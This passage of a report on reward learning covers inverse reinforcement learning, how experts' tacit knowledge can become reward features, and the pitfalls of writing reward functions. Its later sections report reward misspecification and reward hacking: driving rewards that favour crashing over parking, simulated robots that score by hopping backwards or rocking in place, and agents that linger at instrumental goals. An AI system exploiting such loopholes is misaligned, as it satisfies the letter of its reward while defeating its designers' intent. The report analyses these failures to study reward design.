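The basis functions are representative in that, if the fitted policy is accurate, some weighted sum of them is a reward under which the demonstrator is optimal. But they are not compact. In a world with 100 states and five actions, a policy with ten parameters gives ten equations for 500 unknowns, which leaves at least 490 independent features. Even the most flexible policy model leaves at least 100. The method therefore has to use its preference for sharp penalties to choose among them.

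Someone has to choose the policy model for this method. A richer model adds equations, which rule out more rewards, but it may also fit accidental patterns in the demonstrations. In continuous worlds, someone also has to define which states count as near each other, because the method estimates an unvisited state's features from its nearest neighbours. By ordinary distance, a cup five centimetres outside the laptop's edge is close to one five centimetres inside it, but the person cares a great deal about the difference.

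Metelli and colleagues tested the method on a one-dimensional control problem with 20 demonstrations. A program trained on their reward matched the demonstrator's policy more closely, and learned faster, than programs trained on rewards built from hand-chosen features, either squares or absolute values. It also learned faster than a program given the true reward. This speed is useful for training, but the program was relearning the demonstrated task, so the result has little bearing on situations the demonstrations leave out.

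### Features from earlier tasks

A program, like an expert, can bring some experience from outside the demonstrations. In *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022), a program is first trained on several tasks in the same world with known rewards. A neural network learns one set of features φ for all the tasks and separate weights w for each, so that φ · w predicts the task's reward. When someone demonstrates a new task, the program starts from the average of the old weights. If the features suit the new task, the program mainly has to learn the new weights.

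Abdulhai and colleagues tested this on simulated fruit picking, highway driving and roundabout driving. The method outperformed the best competing method with less than a third of the demonstrations. In fruit picking, it predicted the true reward more accurately after 100 demonstrations than the competing methods did after 1,000. The practice mattered most on the roundabout, where the method did poorly without it. On the other two problems, the method still matched or beat all three competing methods without the practice.

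So part of the argument for experts is well supported: a learner that starts with a good representation of what people might want needs fewer demonstrations. But the learner got that representation from practice tasks that people designed. In fruit picking, each practice task rewarded one type of fruit, and the demonstrator then preferred red to orange and ignored green. In driving, the practice rewards concerned speed, lane, collisions and distance to the car in front, and the demonstrator's preferences combined these factors in a new way. The experimenters had therefore decided in advance what a demonstrator could care about. Abdulhai and colleagues name the need to design relevant tasks as the method's limitation.

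The same would happen with the cup. Practice tasks that reward level cups, short paths and a dry laptop would probably yield good features for all three, but nothing in those tasks would train the network to represent the distance to the person's sleeve. But a waiter might find it easier to suggest practice tasks than to write formulas, which would be another way to use what he knows.

### Deep networks on the raw state

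A deep network can replace the feature list altogether by mapping the raw state directly to a reward. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, explain how the maximum entropy version learns. A planner works out how it would behave under the current reward. For each state, the learner subtracts the planner's expected number of visits from the demonstrator's, and multiplies the difference by the effect of the network's parameters on the reward there:

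(visits in the demonstrations − visits by the planner) × ∂r/∂θ

The sum over all states gives the change to the parameters θ. The reward tends to rise in states the demonstrator visits more often than the planner, and to fall in states the planner visits more often. States that neither visits contribute nothing to the sum, so the network's reward there depends on how closely they resemble states it was trained on.

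Experts' knowledge of situations absent from the data should solve this problem. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) states that feature-based rewards generalise better than a direct mapping from states to rewards, and that they transfer between scenarios that share the same features. A later section of this report describes experiments in which rewards built from features taught by people generalise better than those of a deep network.

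The opposing argument is that no list of features can cover every situation. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) hold that rules fail to cover all the interactions between people, robots and their surroundings indoors. They instead learn a reward map that depends on the trajectories of nearby people and the geometry of the scene, so the designers still decided what information the robot could use. For example, neither input would show a wet patch on the floor unless people walked around it.

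### A hand-made cost in city driving

Wulfmeier and colleagues used both expert knowledge and a deep network. They worked with 25,000 demonstrations by 13 drivers in central Milton Keynes, England, and their network turned a grid of laser measurements around the car into a cost (a reward with the sign reversed) for each location. They also had a cost function that engineers had written by hand. It computes the range of heights among the laser points in each grid cell, marks the cell as impassable if the range exceeds a threshold, and widens every obstacle to allow for the vehicle's size.

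This is sensible engineering, but it fails in predictable places. A drivable slope can exceed the threshold, and so can an underpass, where the laser hits both the floor and the ceiling. Stairs can fall below the threshold, and grass can look much like a path.

The researchers first trained the network to reproduce the hand-made cost everywhere on the grid, including places where no driver went, and then refined it with the demonstrations. Nobody had to label any data, because a program can compute the hand-made cost. Both measures in this table compare the model's predictions with what drivers did, and lower values are better.

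| Cost function | Negative log-likelihood of the drivers' routes | Distance between predicted and actual routes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 56.4 | 0.286 |
| Learned from demonstrations only | 47.5 | 0.218 |
| Learned, starting from the hand-made cost | 46.8 | 0.182 |

The learned costs have an advantage here because they are trained to make the demonstrations likely, while the engineers had a different aim. The comparison between the last two rows is fairer. The engineers' knowledge improved the likelihood only slightly but reduced the distance by about a sixth.

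The benefit was larger in a test of safety. Wulfmeier and colleagues mixed real routes with artificial ones that ended in collisions, and checked which routes each cost function accepted. The hand-made cost was very reliable when it accepted a route, but it rejected many drivable ones. The network that started from the hand-made cost was nearly as reliable and accepted far more of the drivable routes. It was also clearly more reliable than the network trained only on demonstrations.

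It also corrected some of the engineers' mistakes. After refinement, the network treated slopes as passable and stairs as obstacles, although it had started by copying a rule that could get both wrong. The only evidence for this is pictures of a few scenes, because nobody knows the true cost of each location. Still, it suggests an advantage of using expert knowledge as a starting point that demonstrations can correct. A fixed feature list permanently excludes whatever the expert forgot.

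Demonstrations can also damage a hand-made cost. Beyond about 13 metres from the car, all the learned costs contained obstacles that weren't there, even in the network that had started from the hand-made cost. The demonstrations were only 13 metres long, but the planner sometimes went further, so training made those distant areas look undesirable. The experts were supposed to provide knowledge of places outside the demonstrations, and the refinement overrode some of it.

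### Features from people, weights from data

The engineers' cost function was the worst of the three at predicting drivers' behaviour, even though height differences and the width of the car are plainly relevant to where one can drive. Its poor predictions came mostly from the fixed rule that combined and thresholded these features. This is a reason to keep having people name the features and using data to determine the weights, as IRL with a fixed feature list does. The waiter could list tilting as a feature without having to say how many metres of extra travel would be as bad as one second of it.

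The division between features from experts and weights from data isn't perfectly clean. Experts often know the sign of a weight, and Choi and Kim point out that their prior can include knowledge about the weights as well as the features. Data may also be needed for more than setting weights. If a slope exceeds the height threshold and a staircase doesn't, no weight on that feature will make the car prefer the slope. The engineers chose the right quantity, but their formula doesn't distinguish a slope from a step.

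### Comparing sources on equal data

None of the experiments above isolates the effect of where the features come from. An experiment that did would compare a list of features from people who do the task with a list of the same length from a program. It would use the same demonstrations and learning algorithm for both, and test them in situations absent from the demonstrations. Baimukashev and colleagues come closest, since they ran the same kind of learner on both lists, but they didn't consult domain experts or test new environments. Abdulhai and colleagues did test new preferences, but against methods that learned without expert-built features. In the driving study, engineers provided the human knowledge, while the drivers, who had the relevant skill, provided only demonstrations.

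Robots that move through crowds would be a good subject for such an experiment, because almost everyone is an expert at walking among other people. Kim and Pineau argue in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot in a crowd should, for example, respect pedestrians' comfort zones rather than aim for the shortest path. Their system extracts features in a separate module before IRL begins, so a feature list from another source could in principle replace that module.

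Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, call feature selection a crucial design choice and compare several feature sets in simulation. Such a comparison can help a designer choose among existing feature sets. To find out whether pedestrians would have written a better one, researchers would have to ask them for their own and test it with the same demonstrations.

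## Why experts cannot simply say what they know

Waiters or pedestrians asked to list what matters would probably leave some things out and get others wrong. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave one reason in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot readily put into words. For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few can explain how.

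Engineers met the same problem when they built expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of these systems, called knowledge acquisition their bottleneck because getting the rules out of the specialists was so hard. A reward learner needs less from specialists than an expert system does. The waiter only has to name what makes one way of carrying a cup better than another, because a planner can work out the movements once it has a reward.

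Experts face four obstacles when they try to say what they know. Part of their skill is automatic, and they may be wrong about their own reasons. Some considerations won't come to mind when the designer asks, and others are such widely shared common sense that experts leave them unsaid.

### Skill that has become automatic

A waiter carrying coffee slows down slightly before each turn so that it doesn't slosh. He learned to do this years ago and no longer notices it. If a designer asks how he carries a cup, he says that he keeps it level, and the designer writes a feature for tilt but none for sudden changes of speed.

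Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, measured how much surgeons leave out when they explain a procedure. They filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors, and told the surgeons to think aloud and describe steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. Each surgeon then described the procedure again from memory, trying to add whatever was missing. Finally, an interviewer who had studied the recordings questioned the surgeons in detail, a technique called cognitive task analysis. The interviews produced a checklist of 26 essential steps and a separate list of decisions.

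The filmed lessons had large gaps by comparison. The surgeons mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps, but explained how to perform only 26% to 50% of them. They covered 25% to 43% of the decisions. All three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers.

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the gaps to practice. They conclude that experts have lost access to the steps and decisions involved because their skill runs largely without conscious attention, whereas a beginner consciously follows facts and instructions. That conclusion seems too strong. The checklist came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so at least one of them must have been able to describe each step when asked the right question. The study also had only one analyst and no independent standard for judging whether a description was complete.

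*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers interviewed three surgeons and drew up a standard list of 46 steps. Three other surgeons, filmed while teaching the procedure, left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In later interviews, these three described on average 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with prompting, so about a third of the steps were still missing.

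These percentages don't directly measure how many reward features would be missing. A planner could find many of the surgical steps itself, given a suitable reward and a model of the body. The decisions are more relevant, because they often depend on a quantity that the surgeon is trying to keep within bounds, and the surgeons covered fewer than half of the decisions. For example, one decision on the colonoscopy list is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. A designer who never heard about it would probably have no feature for force.

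### Reasons that people misreport

The person in the cup example minds a second of tilt twice as much as a second above the laptop. But if the designer asks why she took path B, she might say she was mainly worried about the laptop, since it is expensive and an obvious thing to worry about. If the designer believes her and swaps the two weights, the arm will tilt the cup for up to two seconds to avoid one second above the laptop, whereas she would accept no more than half a second.

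Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that errors of this kind are common. They claim that people who explain a choice usually don't observe the process that produced it, and instead report a cause that seems plausible. They expect these reports to be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate when it is not.

Much of their evidence comes from experiments that changed people's behaviour without changing what they said about themselves. In one, Valins and Ray showed slides to people who feared snakes while playing them what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up before electric shocks but not when snakes appeared. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew that the sounds were not their heartbeats. Yet the two groups' answers did not differ when the researchers asked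 how frightened they were of snakes.

In another experiment, Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions, in conditions that usually lead people to adopt the view they have defended. The students' opinions shifted, but they could not report the change. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that such failures depend on what researchers ask. People can report information that they are attending to, and thinking aloud during a task gives a usable record of that information. When asked about something they never attended to, people have to infer an answer. When asked a general question after many trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?", they may also construct an account instead of remembering one. Ericsson and Simon add that repeated mental processes tend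 to become automatic, which leaves fewer intermediate steps to report.

Both papers hold that people fill gaps by inference, so they agree on more than their conclusions suggest. The important question for features is therefore whether the expert attends to the aspect in question. The waiter can probably report reliably on the laptop, which he watches as he passes it, but only poorly on how he adjusts his wrist. The experiments that Nisbett and Wilson cite may also exaggerate the problem for skilled work, because the researchers arranged influences that participants had little reason to suspect, whereas the laptop is in the waiter's plain view.

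### How well people know their own weights

Psychologists have a more direct way of comparing people's explanations with their behaviour. In judgement analysis, a judge such as a doctor assesses many cases described by the same cues, and researchers fit a statistical model to find the weights that best predict the assessments. This closely resembles IRL with a fixed feature list. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) report that hundreds of studies have found such models useful even if they don't reproduce the mental operations behind the judgements. A learned reward doesn't have to reproduce them either, as long as it ranks the possible paths as the person would.

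A test of self-insight compares the fitted weights with the judge's own description of her policy. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that this involves two attempts to recover the policy, one from her behaviour and one from her words. If the two disagree, the judge may lack insight, but the statistical model may also be wrong, or she may know her policy but be bad at expressing it in numbers. Researchers can avoid that last problem by asking people to recognise their own policy among several. Reilly and Doherty (1992) studied this kind of recognition in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*.

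*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) describes a test in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues'. They identified the policies they had stated no better than those the researchers had derived statistically from their behaviour. This is mildly encouraging for reward inference. If an expert recognises a fitted model as readily as her own description, a designer could show it to her and ask what is wrong with it.

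A second study in the same paper recorded which information 30 family doctors looked at while deciding whether to prescribe. The information they chose resembled their own ratings of how much it influenced them, but not the weights found by judgement analysis. The doctors may have known what they attended to without knowing how much it affected their decisions. Such an expert could still help write a feature list. The list might include some features whose weight should be zero, but these are usually less harmful than missing ones, and the weights can be learned from the demonstrations.

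More recent evidence suggests that people can know their weights quite well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films.

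Part of this success arose because about half of the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, so they only had to remember which one. But even without them, the average correlations were 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also showed other people the same choices and paid them according to how accurately they inferred the chooser's weights. These observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers evidently knew something about their own reasons that an outsider couldn't learn by watching, contrary to Nisbett and Wilson's more pessimistic view. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of only 0.44.

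These participants may have done better than the doctors because they had just made a long series of similar choices, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The statistical model may also matter. Morris and colleagues argue that earlier tests underestimated self-knowledge by assuming that everyone weighs every attribute, whereas only about 40% of their participants did so. The others used shortcuts, such as relying on one attribute. A linear reward can represent that shortcut by setting the other weights to zero, but it may not be able to represent every shortcut an expert uses.

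The researchers also gave participants all nine attributes. The results therefore support asking people about the weights on a list they already have, but don't show that people can produce the list themselves.

### Considerations that do not come to mind

If the designer asks the waiter what matters when carrying coffee across a desk, the waiter may mention the laptop, the tilt of the cup and the length of the route, but forget the sleeve of the person sitting there. He knows the sleeve matters and would say so at once if the designer asked about it.

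*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three studies of this kind of omission. In each, participants wrote down every objective relevant to an important decision of their own. They then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28 to 31 possible objectives and matched these to the objectives they had already written. Any ticked item without a match was an objective they recognised but had not thought of.

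| | Business students, choice of business school | Executives studying part-time, choice of business school | Business students, choice of summer internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the analysis | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Ticked and already on their own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Ticked but missing from their own list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

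In all three studies, people missed more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The students choosing an internship were making that decision at the time, and they had a week to think, a reminder halfway through, and encouragement to consult other people. Their lists were still no more complete than the others'.

People often left out objectives that they considered important. In the second study, participants ranked their ten most important objectives a week after making their lists, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The objective they ranked first was missing from 35% of the original lists, and at least one of their top five was missing from 79%. The internship students rated the objectives they had forgotten at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had remembered.

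The ratings suggest that people ticking boxes for things they hardly care about is not the main reason their own lists looked incomplete, even though ticking takes no effort. Bond and colleagues added an invented objective, the chance to mentor other employees, to the items the internship students rated, and it scored only 2.9. Participants were also generous when matching. One counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as equivalent to opportunities to meet senior managers. With stricter matching, their own lists would have looked even less complete.

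Objectives are much closer to reward features than surgical steps are, since objectives and features both describe what makes one outcome better than another. But a forgotten objective is not always a missing feature, because it may only be a means to an objective the person did list. Bond and colleagues did not separate means from ends. For example, a student who listed a full-time job offer may tick the chance to meet senior managers only because it could lead to an offer. A reward with features for both would count the same concern twice, and it could make a machine pursue meetings for their own sake.

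The participants also weren't experts with decades of practice, although they knew their own lives well enough. In a closer case from business, one of the researchers interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each about the aims of Seagate Software, a company that the disk-drive maker Seagate was assembling from about a dozen acquisitions. He asked about customers, shareholders and other groups in turn, and later sent each executive a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had mentioned 14, or 36%. The executives agreed as a group that the full list represented the company's aims. Each of them may not have personally held all 39 objectives, so 36% may understate how much of their own thinking they reported.

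A follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), traces these omissions to two causes. People may consider too narrow a range of objectives, or they may cover a broad enough range in too little detail. The waiter makes the first mistake if he thinks only about the objects on the desk and never about the people around it. He makes the second if he mentions the laptop but overlooks the phone beside it.

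Elicitation, which is any procedure for obtaining a person's knowledge through questions, tasks or interaction, can rely on recall or recognition. To recall a feature, the expert has to produce it in response to a vague question. To recognise one, he only has to judge whether an item on a list matters to him. Bond and colleagues warn that decision models based only on what people say is important will often leave out relevant variables. In reward inference, this error made a learner without a laptop feature conclude that the person enjoys long paths. A list of candidates reduces the risk, but somebody has to write it, and the expert can't recognise a feature it leaves out.

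### Common sense that goes unsaid

The waiter is unlikely to tell the designer that the arm must not carry hot coffee over someone's head, because it wouldn't occur to him that anyone needed telling. He hasn't forgotten it the way he forgot the sleeve. When he trains a new colleague, he can leave out thousands of such things because the colleague, unlike the arm, already knows them.

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge, including somatic and relational knowledge. Somatic knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle or the waiter's automatic skill. Relational knowledge is what people could put into words if they made the effort, but don't. For example, the ban on coffee over people's heads can be stated in one sentence, but it is hard to realise that it needs stating.

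Experiments on omission seldom show whether experts leave out a step because it seems obvious or because they do it without thinking. The colonoscopy checklist, for example, includes checking that the equipment works and lubricating the instrument before inserting it. Surgeons who leave these steps out may consider them too obvious to mention. Sullivan and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking for complete descriptions, but an expert can't tell from such a request what the listener doesn't know.

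A master list also helps less here than it does with forgotten objectives. Bond and colleagues could cover the choice of an internship fairly well with 29 items, but a list of everything a sensible adult avoids while carrying coffee could go on indefinitely. The expert would recognise nearly every item as important, yet most would make no difference on any particular desk. It may be easier for the expert to watch the arm do something absurd and then name the rule it broke, provided the mistake is harmless.

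### Demonstrating instead of explaining

It seems natural to let experts show what they have trouble saying. Pettersson proposes this in *Gaining Insights From Expert Demonstrations Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a research plan from Jönköping University in Sweden. He argues that an expert who demonstrates how to solve a problem does not need to formalise her knowledge and intuition as functions that a computer can evaluate. He plans to work with experts from two companies on human training and navigation, and later to use the learned rewards to teach beginners.

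Demonstration gets around some of the obstacles. The waiter slows down before turns whether or not he knows he does, and his choices reflect his real weights even if he would misreport them. Demonstration helps less with considerations that never arise in the recordings. If nobody is sitting at the desk, every path avoids people's heads, and the learner gets no evidence that the waiter would avoid them.

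But even when a recording shows the expert's skill, the learner can use that evidence only if its features capture it. Suppose the arm can follow path B at a steady speed or slow down at the corner. Both versions score 0, 0 and 1.6 on the example's three features, so they receive the same reward whatever the weights are. If these are the only two options, the learner has to give each a probability of one half. Even if the waiter slowed down ten times out of ten, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the model, no adjustment of the weights would improve the prediction.

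A deep network doesn't need a feature list if the raw state includes the cup's speed as well as its position. But it must then learn from the recordings alone that speed matters at corners, and not, for example, that this particular corner is a good place to linger. A person who knows that the waiter is trying not to spill the coffee can rule out many such wrong interpretations before any learning starts.

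The Japanese company Matsushita, now Panasonic, had a similar difficulty in 1985, when it couldn't get the home bread-making machine it was developing to knead dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel. After imitating him and practising for some time, she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The team then experimented for a year before a prototype could reproduce the movement. The baker had been demonstrating it every day, but the engineers could not build it into a machine until Tanaka had identified what to look for.

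## Turning a named concern into a function

Once an expert has named a concern, the designer still has to build it into the machine, as Matsushita's engineers did with the baker's twist. Suppose the waiter says, "Keep the cup a comfortable distance from the laptop." A new colleague would need no further instructions, but a feature has to return a number for every position of the cup. Many functions fit the waiter's sentence, and some of them rank the same two paths in opposite orders.

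### Choosing a formula for the cup

The designer has to decide what to measure. If the waiter is afraid of knocking the cup against the screen, the straight-line distance between cup and laptop is a reasonable choice. If he is afraid of spilling coffee on the keyboard, horizontal distance is better. A cup held 0.35 m directly above the keyboard has a straight-line distance of 0.35 m but a horizontal distance of zero.

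A distance also needs a reference point on each object. If the robot's software stores the laptop's position as its centre, the easiest formula measures from there. If the laptop is 0.34 m wide, a cup 0.30 m to the side of its centre is only 0.13 m from its edge. The waiter almost certainly means the edge but wouldn't think to say so.

"Comfortable" suggests a threshold, a distance beyond which the waiter no longer minds. Suppose he puts it at 0.30 m. At each step, the designer can record the shortfall, which is how far inside that limit the cup is. Path P keeps the cup 0.25 m from the laptop for five steps. Path Q brings it to 0.10 m once and keeps it at 0.40 m for the other four steps. The shortfalls add up to 0.25 for P and 0.20 for Q, so Q is better by total shortfall. If only the worst shortfall counts, P gets 0.05 and Q gets 0.20, so P is better. The table adds three more formulas that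 fit the sentence equally well, and lower numbers are better in all of them.

| Feature | Path P | Path Q | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall | 0.25 | 0.20 | Q |
| Worst shortfall | 0.05 | 0.20 | P |
| Total of the squared shortfalls | 0.0125 | 0.0400 | P |
| Number of steps inside the threshold | 5 | 1 | Q |
| Total shortfall, with the threshold at 0.28 m | 0.15 | 0.18 | P |

In the last row, changing the threshold by two centimetres reverses the ranking, yet someone who has to put a number on "comfortable" will probably choose a round one. The shape of the curve matters as much as the threshold. Counting steps treats a cup at 0.29 m like a cup touching the screen, whereas squaring makes one close approach count for more than several mild ones.

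A feature's scale can affect what the learner infers, even though the learner can adjust the weight to compensate. If the designer switches from metres to centimetres, every shortfall becomes 100 times larger and the weight it needs becomes 100 times smaller. Many methods penalise squared weights, and that penalty shrinks by a factor of 10,000, so the learner becomes more likely to attribute behaviour to the distance to the laptop.

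The designer also has to decide how to combine the values over time. If they are summed, the arm can improve its score by rushing past the laptop. If they are averaged, it can improve its score by waiting somewhere safe. Five extra steps far from the laptop would cut P's average shortfall from 0.05 to 0.025, below Q's 0.04. Using the worst shortfall avoids both problems, but it isn't a sum of separate values for each state. To use it in an ordinary reward, the designer has to include the worst shortfall so far in the state and penalise the arm only when that number rises.

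Finally, the right distance depends on context. A full cup needs more room than an empty one, and an open laptop more than a closed one. A later section describes how people can teach a robot this kind of dependence.

Asking the waiter why he keeps his distance could help the designer with many of these choices. If someone might bump the arm at any moment, every step near the laptop adds some risk, which is a reason to add up the risk over all the steps. If the danger is that the cup will catch the edge of the screen, the closest approach matters most.

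Adjusting the weights cannot correct a wrong choice of function here. Suppose P and Q are otherwise equal, the waiter consistently takes P, and the designer has chosen the total shortfall. The learner can make P more likely than Q only by giving the shortfall a positive weight. That weight would imply that the waiter likes having coffee near the laptop, even though the designer included the concern he named.

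### Three concerns about driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tried to formalise three concerns for a self-driving car: progress towards the destination, obeying the law and the passengers' experience. For progress, they considered the share of the route that the car covers in each step, which adds up to 1 over a complete trip. By this measure, a car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and never sets off on the others, although the researchers would much rather use the second car.

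A better measure would reflect how useful each drop-off point is to the passenger. That depends on information the car is unlikely to have, such as whether someone going to a drugstore needs urgent medicine or a snack.

Legal penalties are hard to put on a single scale because they include fines, lost hours and perhaps time in prison, with no obvious way to convert one into another. Passengers' experience is hard to measure at all. A driver who brakes late may frighten passengers even when there is no danger, and surveys after every ride would be intrusive and biased. Knox and colleagues wonder if it would be better to record whether passengers use the service again.

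They did not finish a formula for any of the three, but they suggest expressing every concern in money so that the designer can add them without weights. They were surprised by how much of the conversion had already been done. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Their work was an exercise by a few researchers, not an experiment, but it is unusually relevant because it deals with single attributes instead of whole rewards.

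### Published rewards for driving

Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counts writing a reward among the hardest parts of applying reinforcement learning to real problems. An audit by Knox and colleagues supports him. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare the total reward for a drive that crashes halfway with the total for staying parked. In seven of those nine, the crash earned the higher total.

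The audit also estimated how often a car could crash before staying parked would earn more reward than driving. In an example from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, more than it would earn parked. The two options earn the same when one trip in six ends in a crash.

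By the same reasoning, Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even the strictest of the nine published rewards would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where ordinary safety standards don't apply.

Some designers may have kept the penalty for collisions low on purpose. If the penalty is high, a learner that crashes constantly at first can settle on not driving, which is the right choice at its current skill level, and may then never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The low penalties don't prove that the designers misjudged how bad a crash is, but the reward functions they wrote still encode the wrong preference.

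The audit also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a way of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, instead of its result. Good drivers usually do these things in ordinary traffic, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Similar gaps exist outside driving. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that simulated robots can earn high scores on standard walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Checking each part of a reward separately is not always enough, either. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), which deals with simulated arm movements, warns that reasonable terms can combine into a loophole, and that patching each loophole with another penalty tends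 to overcomplicate the reward.

### Four numbers for a hungry agent

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people write a reward function, whereas an audit shows only the finished one. The participants came from four American research universities, and most were doctoral students. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. In a one-hour session, each had to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another.

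The agent's goal was to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It was hungry unless it had just eaten, and it could not eat while thirsty. On each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. One correct answer was to reward the goal directly, with 1 for both fed states and 0 for both hungry ones.

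The researchers computed the best behaviour under each participant's reward and checked whether it kept the agent fed for as long as possible. It did for 83% of the rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

The main cause was a misunderstanding of how rewards accumulate. When participants explained their choices, 83% weighed up how good each state was, and only 30% considered what the agent would collect over time. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. These numbers are sensible as a judgement of the agent's prospects, since a hungry agent that isn't thirsty can go and eat.

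Yet under this reward the agent does best by drinking forever. If it stays at the water, it earns 0.3 on most steps and −1 on about one in ten, which averages a little under 0.2 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Even if the agent gets there before becoming thirsty, it earns 0.3 per step on the way, 1 per step for about ten steps of eating, and −1 per step on the thirsty walk back. That averages roughly 0.15 per step, and the average is lower if the agent becomes thirsty sooner.

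Recognising the problem did not always prevent it. Another participant explained aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gave this state 0.5. With food and water in opposite corners, the agent stayed at the water.

Trial and error is the usual remedy. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had used it for their most recent reward. But the result of a test run depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had tried an earlier reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them gave up a reward that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm for a reward that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

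This evidence about features is indirect, because the participants didn't have to write any. The grid supplied perfect measurements of hunger and thirst. The study also covers only one small task, and neither it nor the driving audit tested people like the waiter, who know the task but not reinforcement learning. Still, writing a feature that adds up over time is unlikely to be easier than choosing those four numbers, since it requires the same foresight as well as decisions about what to measure and where to put the threshold.

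### Why ratings do not avoid the problem

A designer could ask the waiter to rate individual states and let a program fit a function to his answers. Suppose he rates his comfort from 0 to 10 and gives 7 to a cup at 0.25 m and 10 to a cup at 0.40 m. Path P then totals 35. The four distant steps of path Q total 40, so Q scores higher even if he gives the close approach a zero. If he prefers P, he would have to rate the close approach below −5 for P to score higher, and the scale doesn't allow that. Each rating may be honest, but he would have to know that the program adds them up and adjust his answers accordingly.

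When paths differ in length, the zero point of the rating scale can change which one the arm prefers. Ten steps rated 7 add up to 70 and five steps rated 10 add up to 50, so an arm that maximises the total takes the longer, less comfortable path. If the designer subtracts 10 from every rating, the totals become −30 and 0, and the arm takes the shorter path. The waiter's ratings don't determine which zero point is right.

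If the waiter is concerned about the worst shortfall, whether a shortfall of 0.05 m matters depends on whether the cup has already been closer, so ratings of individual cup positions cannot express his concern. He also cannot rate every state, because 13 state variables with ten possible values each give ten trillion states. The program therefore has to extend his ratings to states he has not seen. If he has rated only cups at desk height, his ratings may fit straight-line distance and horizontal distance equally well, and the designer still has to decide what to measure.

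People may also rate how promising a state is, as most of Booth and colleagues' participants did. A robot arm that receives such ratings as rewards at every step can score well by waiting beside its destination, like the agent in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that never leaves its instrumental goal.

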